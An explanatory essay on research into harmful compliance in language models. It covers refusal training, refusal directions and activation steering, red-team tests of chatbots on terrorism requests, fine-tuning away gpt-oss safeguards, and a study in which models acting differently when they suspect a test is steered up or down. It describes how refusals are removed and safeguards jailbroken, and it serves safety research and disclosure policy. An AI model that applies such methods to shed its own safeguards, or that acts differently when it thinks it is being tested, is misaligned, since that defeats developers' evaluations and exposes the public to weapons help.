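# Publishing research on why language models comply with harmful requests: benefits, misuse and disclosure

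## How models refuse harmful requests and how researchers look inside them

Large language models are programs that generate text a fragment at a time. Developers train the chat versions, like ChatGPT and Claude, to answer most requests but refuse some, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a stranger's computer. Sometimes a model helps with a harmful request anyway, which is called harmful compliance. Some researchers study it by sending models test requests and counting how many they answer. Others measure the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and change those numbers to see how the answer changes.

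When researchers find the internal signal that accompanies refusal, a company can use the finding to monitor or strengthen that signal, and someone who wants a model with no refusals can use the same finding to learn where to interfere. Researchers therefore have to decide which experiments to run, how much to publish and whom to tell first. Those decisions depend on technical facts, chiefly what refusal training does to a model and who can change the model afterwards.

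### How training produces a refusal

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments, and it picks up most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. In post-training, the developers shape how it answers. They start with example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output) until it produces similar replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the weights again to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

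How a model responds to harmful requests depends a lot on what the scoring system rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's older practice of sorting requests into safe ones to answer in full and unsafe ones to refuse outright. This worked against openly malicious requests but was brittle elsewhere. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture. It answered completely when the question was phrased like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the phrasing was a little more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

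For GPT-5, OpenAI began judging the safety of the answer instead of the request. In training, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, which are multiplied together. A very helpful answer with a safety score of 0 therefore scores 0 overall, while a refusal that points the user to something safe and useful can still score fairly well. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, Yuan and colleagues found that the change made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear and left safety on openly malicious requests about the same. OpenAI was testing its own method, though the tests included a controlled pair of models that differed only in their safety training. The change also complicates later measurements, because a model trained this way often gives part of an answer, so "refused or complied" no longer covers every case.

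The training method also changes how a model computes a refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three post-training methods in three open models of eight or nine billion weights. Training on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. No method met all three of the researchers' goals: refusal spread over more than a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits could correct.

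Safety training makes a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, but what the model would need to produce that answer mostly stays in its weights. Jain and colleagues argue that this training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings.

The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept the knowledge out from the start. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents related to dual-use biology, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on such text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, covering 300 million fragments of text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining typically fail within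 a few hundred steps. That is very little training for learning a subject, so the quick recovery suggests that those models had the knowledge all along.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) also write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge but much less well for simple tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. A developer can leave virology out of the training text, but there is no comparable body of text to leave out that would make a model refuse.

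### Who can alter a model, and who can repair it

If the knowledge remains, it matters who can access the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on its operator's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Some arrangements fall in between, such as letting customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples.

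An operator can watch how people use a hosted model, block accounts, filter its inputs and outputs, and replace it quickly. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month and that OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. Anyone who runs such a model can also switch off the filters that came with it, and the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone adopt it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), sites that host downloads can remove a model, which is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but determined ones can keep or find other copies.

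Openness also has large benefits, and research on refusal is one of the fields that depend on it. Outside scientists can read a model's internal numbers only if they have access to its weights, so independent work of this kind almost has to use open-weight models. The same access lets misusers look for weaknesses that may carry over to similar closed models, a risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models only several months behind the best proprietary systems.

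### Activations, directions and steering

For each fragment of text, each layer of a model computes a list of numbers called the activation, which has several thousand entries in a mid-sized model. Each layer adds its output to the list it receives and passes the result on, so information builds up until the model produces its next fragment of text.

Single entries in the list are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have had more success with directions, which are patterns across the numbers associated with a concept or behaviour. One common way to find a direction is to compare two averages.

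Suppose a model's activations consisted of only three numbers. The average activation is (2, 1, 0) over a set of harmful requests and (0, 1, 1) over a set of harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (2, 0, −1). On average, the first number is higher for harmful requests, the third is lower, and the second doesn't help tell the two sets apart.

A new request has the activation (0.5, 1, 0.8). We find its position along the direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by the length of the direction, √(2² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 2.24. This gives (1.0 + 0 − 0.8) / 2.24 = 0.09. On the same scale, the harmful average is 1.79 and the harmless average is −0.45, so the midpoint is 0.67. The new request is therefore on the harmless side. It may be harmless, or it may be a harmful request put in innocent words.

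A developer who wants the model to be more cautious can add half the difference, (1, 0, −0.5), to the activation. The result, (1.5, 1, 0.3), has a reading of 1.21, well past the midpoint. The later layers then use the altered activation, and in a real model this would make refusal more likely. This technique, called activation steering, changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a direction while it runs. It leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect ends when the developer stops adding to the activation.

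Steering takes little compute and can have large effects. But Barez and colleagues report that a direction found with one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and that there is no sign when a steering intervention has stopped working.

Researchers can also detect a signal inside a model without knowing what the signal does. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful material until they complied with the overwhelming majority of harmful requests. It then fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to the activations that 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests produced. In the later layers, the probe still told the two kinds apart, with a score above 0.97 for all three models. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models still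 computed something that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had mostly stopped leading to refusal.

A probe establishes only a correlation. The information it detects may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on the answer, or it may be another property that occurs alongside harmfulness. To test for causation, the experimenter changes the activation along the direction, keeps the request and the weights the same, and compares the answers with and without the change. If refusals become more common as the activation along the direction increases, the direction affects refusal, at least in that model and on those requests.

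Even intervening on a model does not fully explain its behaviour. An intervention can disturb several things at once, and a test may find no effect because the model has another route to the same behaviour. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified the refusal direction, a direction whose strength affects whether a model refuses. Barez and colleagues caution that finding one direction that works does not rule out others.

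How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the use. Changing a model's behaviour requires causal evidence. An activation monitor, which reads activations to flag harmful requests or outputs, can rely on a correlation alone, provided the correlation holds up when people try to evade detection. Barez and colleagues describe one experiment in which simple probes detected a deliberately planted hidden behaviour with a score above 0.99, without anyone having to work out the mechanism first.

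### Counting compliance

Causal tests and outside tests both require a person or a program to judge whether each of thousands of answers counts as compliance. The usual summary figure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Papers tend to call this figure the attack success rate when the test uses jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse.

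The simplest way to measure compliance is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count everything else as compliance. This miscounts answers that open with an apology or a warning and then give the harmful instructions, as well as answers that avoid every stock phrase but contain nothing useful. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks and defences, says such checks "measure format".

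The alternative is to have another model read the answer, either a classifier built for the purpose or a general chat model with written instructions (a judging model). In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers in which researchers attacked models to test them. Thirty-nine used specialised classifiers, 35 used judging models, 14 used phrase matching and 13 used human readers, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

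The team then ran eight scorers on the same answers from two open models. One of the researchers had read 1,040 of those answers and marked 48 as harmful successes, a rate of 4.6 per cent. The rate for a single model ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the scorer. Four of the scorers compare with the human reading as follows.

| Scorer | Harmful successes missed (of 48) | Other answers wrongly counted |
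|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 |

Many of OpenAI Moderation's false alarms were refusals, flagged because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier often failed to flag fake news and fake reviews. Because of these errors, the two tools gave different results on which model was more vulnerable, while the human labels showed almost no difference between the models. A judging model with explicit criteria and a yes-or-no answer matched the human labels best. The human labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

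Small choices in how a judging model is used can matter as much as the choice of judge. When a judge graded answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent. *SoK* reports that harmfulness rates for the same saved answers differed by 71 to 87 percentage points, depending on whether the judge saw the original harmful request or the disguised version that the model had received.

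Judging models can err in either direction. For *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people independently labelled 300 answers. In five cases both labelled an answer safe that the judging model had called compliant, and the reverse never occurred. In a similar check of 200 answers for *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the judging model agreed with people 93 per cent of the time, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had missed harm that people saw. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found differences by subject, with judging models generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit violence.

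A difference of two or three points between models may therefore be an artefact of the scorer. Larger differences are more reliable. The stronger of two attacks scored higher than the weaker one on all eight of Wan and colleagues' scorers, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points.

Wan and colleagues distinguish doing what a request asks from producing something that could cause harm. A model may comply with a request for weapon instructions but get them wrong, or repeat information found in library books. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from ordinary public sources, and a compliance rate does not measure it even if every response is scored correctly.

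### Whether a publication helps attackers or defenders

Knowledge and tools that can be used for both protection and harm are dual-use, and so is most research on refusal. Barez and colleagues write that steering can induce harmful behaviour as easily as it can suppress it. Calling a paper dual-use therefore helps very little in judging whether to publish it. It is more useful to consider the paper's marginal risk, which is the risk that publication adds to what was already possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies this idea to releases of open-weight models and warns that many small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one. The same warning applies to papers.

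The most careful treatment of the problem, Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), predates today's chat models. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and critics responded with arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments also apply to AI. They considered only deliberate misuse and protection against it, leaving the other benefits of open science to be weighed separately.

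To assess how much publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what would-be misusers would have learned anyway, since some could make the discovery themselves and others would hear of it from one another. They then consider whether misusers can use what they read. A paper might contain everything an attack requires, or only an idea that takes skill and money to apply. Knowledge meant for defence can sometimes help attackers too, as when the design of a detector shows how to avoid it. Publication therefore gives the most help to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to have made it. Who falls in this zone depends on the form of publication. A bare scientific insight mainly helps experts, while working code also helps people with much less skill.

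Defenders may also have known about the flaw already, in which case the warning is worth little to them. If they did not, its value depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put into use. The flaw may be superficial or part of how the system works. Fixing it for everybody may require action by only one company or by thousands of separate owners.

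Ordinary software does well by these standards. A programmer can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Software therefore suits coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can repair it and publishes after an agreed delay. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted software flaws with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys in each building. They expected misuse of AI to resemble the locks more often than the software, because it tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would on balance reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

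Weaknesses in refusal share features with both the software case and the master key. A jailbreak of a hosted model is close to the software case, since one operator can change the model or its filters for everyone at once, although the underlying knowledge stays in the model and another jailbreak may reach it. A method that works on open-weight models is closer to the master key, since the developer can build the next model differently but every copy already downloaded keeps the weakness.

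Barez and colleagues argue that dual use does not justify restricting the research itself, because open publication lets outsiders repeat the work and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They still want authors to hold back detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the danger warrants it, and to work with developers before publishing flaws in deployed models. Shevlane and Dafoe could accept much of this, since they treat publication as a range of options. An author can release an insight without the code, for example, or share a tool only with other researchers. The main disagreement is over how open publication should be by default, which is easier to settle for a particular publication than in general. The 2020 framework reduces to four questions about that publication.

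1. What did misusers gain? The answer depends on how much of the work the publication did for them, how many people could use it, and whether the answers they then got from models gave them real uplift.
2. What did defenders gain? This could be a warning they lacked, or an understanding of the flaw good enough to build a safeguard on.
3. Was repair possible? A remedy has to exist, and it also has to reach the models that people are actually using.
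4. Would others soon have found the same thing? If so, publication changed less, for attackers and defenders alike.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular use of the last of these. Researchers sometimes defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group was about to publish the same result. If every group reasons that way, all the risky results get published, and each group can say that its own paper made no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. They do count the possibility that attackers would have discovered the result themselves, because restraint among researchers would not have prevented it. Knowing that a rival laboratory was six months behind helps to estimate what a paper changed, but in their view it does not excuse the decision to publish.

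## Testing models with harmful requests

Researchers can send a model harmful requests and grade its answers without access to its weights. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, did this with 27 models and published the results in July 2026 as *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. The group funded the work itself and described it as a pilot for a larger benchmark.

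### The counter-terrorism pilot

The organisation's staff listed about 150 ways of misusing AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. They wrote the requests in three versions that differed only in the stated purpose: the user said they wanted to cause harm, mentioned no particular purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. Each test consisted of one question in English and one answer, with no follow-up or jailbreak. Four of the models were hosted and 23 were open-weight, including two that outsiders had already altered to stop them refusing.

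Of the nearly 2,500 answers, 57 per cent were full refusals. In another 15 per cent, the model warned about the danger but then supplied the content. Phrase matching might have counted those answers as refusals, raising the refusal rate to 72 per cent.

Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be doing research. The technical content was identical, so the models were reacting to the stated purpose. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, sees this as a structural weakness, because developers train a model both to help genuine researchers and to refuse attackers, and a claim of research brings those aims into conflict. Developers surely intend some difference, since a researcher should get more help than a self-declared attacker. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, and the model has no way to check.

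Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The two altered models, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, ranked lowest along with two models from the French company Mistral. Among the unaltered models, whether a model was open or hosted did not explain its rank.

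To estimate uplift, the team had an automated agent run web searches equivalent to a given request and collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time. The team then graded what the model's answer added. Tech Against Terrorism reports that about a third of all answers gave usable help beyond an ordinary search. According to Hadley, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

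This comparison is much more useful than a compliance rate alone, but it depends on how good the searching agent was, since a weak agent would make every model look more dangerous. The comparison also covers only text. Following instructions takes materials, skill and nerve, and the pilot didn't measure whether a model's answer would have helped anyone get further.

### What single requests leave out

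The pilot was also small for the number of comparisons it made. Nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models is about 92 per model, or about 31 per model for each stated purpose, which is little more than one request per kind of misuse. With 92 answers, a compliance rate near 50 per cent has a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way. That is small enough to separate the top of the ranking from the bottom, but too large to order the models in between. The difference between 17 and 42 per cent is much more reliable because it pools answers from all the models.

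Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a conservative floor, since real users can rephrase a request and try again. Persistence helps more against some models than others. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000. Two models could refuse the same share of blunt single questions and still differ this much in the cost of a sustained attack.

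Single requests can also make a model look worse than it is, because they leave out context that would have made it more cautious. In March 2026 the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published a test of ten chatbots in which testers posed as 13-year-olds planning violence. Eight of the ten gave help, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Claude refused in 49 of 72 cases. In one refusal, printed by Gizmodo, the user had asked where to buy knives in Dublin, which would have looked like an ordinary shopping question on its own. Claude declined because the same user had earlier asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school.

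Other groups now test whole conversations. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark in which a simulated user talks to a chatbot and evaluators score the complete exchange. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, reports on a test of 11 chatbots by the Christchurch Call Foundation, which was set up after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. These tests measure whether a chatbot deepens a user's grievance, and it can do this without giving any forbidden instructions.

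In October, Tech Against Terrorism followed the pilot with hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five models failed. That figure depends heavily on how failure was defined. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. If a model gives such an answer to one request in a hundred, its chance of failing over 300 requests is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A strict rule makes sense where one good answer could be enough for an attacker, but more models will fail a longer test even if they are no worse. The share of models that failed therefore can't be compared with the pilot's figure of a third, which is a share of answers.

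### Raising compliance on purpose

The pilot mostly tested models without modifying them. Many other experiments deliberately make a model more compliant before testing it, because refusals can hide what it knows. A model that refuses every question about pathogens gets the same score whether it knows nothing about them or a great deal. This may not matter much for a hosted model while the refusals hold, but it matters a lot for an open-weight model, because other people will remove the refusals and then use the model's knowledge.

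Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at FAR.AI, measured the difference. They multiplied a model's accuracy on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it complied with, then did the same after removing the safeguards. They call the increase the safety gap. Suppose one model answers 40 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and a larger one answers 80 per cent, and removing safeguards raises compliance from 5 to 95 per cent in both. The two models look almost equally safe with safeguards, scoring 0.02 and 0.04, but their scores rise to 0.38 and 0.76 without them. In two real families of models, with between half a billion and 405 billion weights, the researchers found that the gap grew with model size.

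Raising a model's compliance before testing a safeguard also reduces the number of requests needed to detect the safeguard's effect. Suppose a model complies with 1 per cent of harmful requests and a new safeguard halves that rate. A researcher who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, must send about 4,700 requests to each version of the model. If the safeguard halved a starting rate of 50 per cent instead, about 55 requests to each version would be enough. However, a safeguard that works on a weakened model may not help an intact one by the same amount.

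### OpenAI's worst-case study

The most thorough published example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that counting a released model's refusals has one key flaw, since a determined attacker would modify the model. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the model further until it refused almost none of the unsafe requests, with little loss of general ability, and then trained it in biology and in breaking into computer systems.

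In biology, retraining had a large effect on some tests. The released model refused every question in a set about the stages of creating a biological threat, so it scored zero. The retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent on that set, but remained below the experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, rather than to the model learning more biology.

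The cybersecurity results hardly changed. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training raised scores on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, and no version could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI wanted to know whether releasing the model would add much to what attackers already had. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be under its "High" risk threshold. On tests by an outside group, SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*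 (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that even the retrained model did not reach High. OpenAI then released the original model but not the retrained versions.

OpenAI was testing its own product shortly before launch, so it had an interest in finding the risk low. But the design works against that interest in one way, because Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no comparable training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it would if all the models had been trained alike. The estimate of absolute risk is weaker, because they may have missed abilities that better data or tools would bring out. They also expected their reassuring result to become outdated, writing that even small open models might reach the High capability level if progress continued at a similar pace.

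### Hadley's demand for a test before release

In July 2026 Hadley wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published a test of removing the model's guardrails. He wants every developer to try this before release and publish the results. He does not want a ban on open models, but he thinks a restricted release, or none, may be proportionate if a model is very capable and its guardrails are easy to remove.

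OpenAI had published something very similar eleven months earlier. It removed the refusals from its own model, reported a refusal rate near zero and used the result to decide whether to release the model. Hadley's claim is therefore too strong as a statement about the whole field.

The two tests measure different things. Hadley's test measures how much money and skill it takes to remove the guardrails, and how much removing them damages the model. OpenAI assumed that a capable attacker would succeed and measured what the model could do afterwards. Because OpenAI used its best internal training techniques, its result is weak evidence of what an amateur could do with a cheap method. OpenAI's test also covered biology and cybersecurity, whereas much of Hadley's list concerns things like planning and avoiding detection.

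OpenAI's test seems more useful at present for deciding whether to release a model. Researchers had already removed the refusals from many open models, so a resistance test like Hadley's would usually confirm what everyone expects. It would become informative once developers had safeguards that might hold, and publishing the results would put some pressure on developers to build them. Hadley's claim about other companies is better supported. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the public reports of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2025 and found no sign that any of them had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

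### When a model treats a request as a test

All these measurements depend on models behaving in tests as they would with real users. Models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes remark that the user may be testing them. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, asked whether this affects compliance. They use "test awareness" to mean only that such remarks appear in the reasoning, and make no claim about awareness in the human sense.

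Abdelnabi and Salem, the two Microsoft researchers, wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair mentioned a plausible website or organisation, and the other mentioned an obviously made-up one. A judging model marked the passages in which three open-weight models reasoned about being tested. The researchers used the activations on those passages to train a probe that recognised such reasoning with 93 to 95 per cent accuracy. They then edited the models' weights along the probe's direction, a method related to activation steering, to make the reasoning more or less common. On 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the model QwQ reasoned about being tested 23 per cent of the time before editing, 55 per cent after they strengthened the tendency and never after they suppressed it.

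However, compliance did not change significantly on HarmBench or on Abdelnabi and Salem's own requests. They suspected that their judging model was missing partial compliance in long answers, so they built a second test of 150 paired tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real or an invented university. The model had to carry out each task by filling in a call to a document-making tool, and a program counted any non-empty call as compliance. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model carried out.

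| Model | Institution named | Unedited | Test awareness lowered | Test awareness raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| QwQ | Invented | 69.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 | Invented | 37.5 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 |
| Distill-Qwen | Invented | 20.8 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

The clearest result, which needs no editing, is that each model was much more willing to forge a document for an invented university than for a real one. A researcher who used only invented names would therefore report nearly twice the compliance rate.

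The effects of the edits are harder to interpret. Raising test awareness made QwQ and Distill-Qwen considerably more compliant, as if a test had no consequences. In Qwen3, lowering it doubled compliance with the real tasks, which Abdelnabi and Salem take as evidence that reasoning about a possible test had made the model less compliant. They may be right, but the edit may instead have weakened refusal directly, and raising test awareness did not make Qwen3 any less compliant. With only 150 tasks, the changes of two or three points in the table could be due to chance. The measure of compliance is also crude, since a model that filled in the form with a refusal would count as having complied.

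The second test also doesn't explain why the first found no effect. Abdelnabi and Salem changed both the task and the scoring method, so either could be responsible. Test awareness may affect what a model does with a tool but have little effect on what it writes.

When the researchers used steering to raise QwQ's test awareness on the tool tasks, the model became less cautious. Observation alone had suggested the opposite. On the first set of requests, before any steering, QwQ complied 16 per cent of the time in passages where it reasoned about a test, compared with 39 per cent in passages without such reasoning. The researchers think this difference arose because the milder requests gave the model less reason to suspect a test.

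A compliance rate therefore measures a model in a particular situation. No general correction can turn it into a rate for ordinary use, because it may be too high or too low. In the counter-terrorism tests, some of the October requests began with the user announcing that they were a terrorist, according to CBS News. Few real attackers would write that, and a model could easily treat it as a test. The rates are most reliable for comparing requests sent under the same conditions, and even then two models may respond differently to the same signs of a test.

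### The ethics of asking for harm

In these experiments, researchers deliberately request dangerous material, and they get it when they remove the model's refusals. To justify such an experiment, they have to show that the risk is real, that no milder test would answer the question, that the outputs stay contained, and that the results reach people who can act on them.

There is some direct evidence that the risk is real. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which an AI model gave operational help with terrorism or mass violence. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. The objection is that concern is not evidence, and that a link between a chatbot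 and an attack doesn't show that the attack would have failed without it. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) also reports that the October study found no terrorist or extremist group using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. Hadley accepts that terrorists are slow to adopt new technology and prefer cheap, simple tools, but he thinks an open-weight model without refusals is now both. The evidence seems sufficient to justify an inexpensive test that produces a few thousand pages of text, but building a model specialised in biological threats needs a stronger case.

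Researchers can often test a model with harmless tasks instead of harmful requests, though whether these are enough depends on the research question. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used and introduced an error for the model to diagnose. Finding the error takes practical knowledge that a weapons project would also need, but the answer is harmless. In cybersecurity, researchers can use puzzles in deliberately vulnerable practice software. The gpt-oss results suggest that such tasks can often replace experiments on a model with its refusals removed, because the released model refused many requests on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests and on none of the cybersecurity tests.

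Stand-ins cover only single steps, so someone has to judge how far success on those steps implies success at the whole task. They also can't measure willingness, since a model that helps with a routine laboratory procedure may still refuse to help with a weapon. To account for willingness, Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge and compliance on separate sets of questions, and published the dangerous questions without answers. Multiplying the two figures assumes that a model knows as much about the requests it accepts as about the ones it refuses, which may be false. Dombrowski and colleagues also considered a direct test using realistic requests and expert answers, but they knew of no existing collection and thought that publishing one could be a security risk.

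Containment depends partly on what researchers release. OpenAI withheld its retrained models and described its methods only in general terms. Withholding the biology version kept outsiders from getting a model that required scarce data and expensive training. Withholding the version that only stopped refusing achieved less, because others can make their own from the public model. Abdelnabi and Salem, by contrast, released their code and data. They acknowledged that people could use the method to increase harmful compliance, but argued that leaving test awareness unexamined would hide how models behave at their worst.

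The outputs can also harm the people who grade them. Reading violent or abusive material for a living can do lasting damage. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators in the United States who said the work had harmed their mental health. A grader may read hundreds of attack plans, and one who reads detailed weapon instructions also gains dangerous knowledge. Judging models can do most of the reading, and a check like the tool-call count requires nobody to read anything. But someone still has to read a sample to check the automatic scores, as one member of Wan and colleagues' team did. Researchers can limit the harm by keeping the human sample small, rotating the work, letting people opt out of subjects and offering counselling.

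The law also limits this testing. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 the Act has listed academic research and journalism as examples. A non-profit or a company's safety team may have to argue that its testing qualifies. The rules on sexual images of children are stricter. United States federal law has no general exemption for researchers, so a tester cannot lawfully generate such images to see whether a model will produce them. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run such tests. Operators of hosted models may also forbid harmful requests in their terms of use and close a tester's account.

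Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes after the March test of chatbots, according to Gizmodo, which suggests that results can reach people able to act on them. But a company could fix little beyond the published examples, and only repeating the test with new requests would reveal that. Would-be attackers can also use published rankings to learn which models to try and which subjects the safeguards cover badly. The pilot probably gives them little help, because anyone can put one blunt question to a dozen models in an afternoon.

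Timing matters more for open-weight models. In the October study, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after someone removed its refusals. According to The Express Tribune, Meta replied that its models undergo safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful uses, but neither can change the copies people already have. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received the company's test results while OpenAI could still decide to withhold the weights.

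## The 2024 paper that traced refusal to one direction

The tests described so far count refusals but don't show how a model produces them. In the winter of 2023–24, a small team in a training programme for AI safety researchers, supervised by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, tried to find out how. They first looked for a circuit, the components inside a model that detect a harmful request and pass the signal along. In a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, they found a handful of components that could set off a refusal by themselves. But the model still refused strongly when they switched those components off, so it must have had other ways to produce a refusal.

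After giving up on single components, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared whole activations, which worked much better. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they reported that one direction was enough to turn refusal on or off in every model they tried.

### Turning refusal on and off

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, as in the three-number example earlier. The resulting direction might only correlate with refusal, so they then strengthened and suppressed it to test whether it caused refusal.

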